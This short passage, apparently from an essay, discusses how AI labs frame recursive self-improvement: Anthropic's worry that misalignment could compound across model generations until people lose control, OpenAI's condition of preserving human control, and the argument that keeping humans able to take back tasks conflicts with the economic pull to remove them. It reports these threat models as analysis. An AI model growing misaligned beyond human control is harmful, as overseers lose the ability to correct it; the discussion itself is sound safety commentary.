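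Anthropic worries that, in its third future, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that the decision to proceed must depend on whether it can preserve human control. A gradual hand-off would let people give an agent more freedom on one kind of task and withdraw it if the results went wrong. To do this, the laboratory must keep enough people who can still do the work, but under Amdahl's law these are the people it has the strongest reason to remove.
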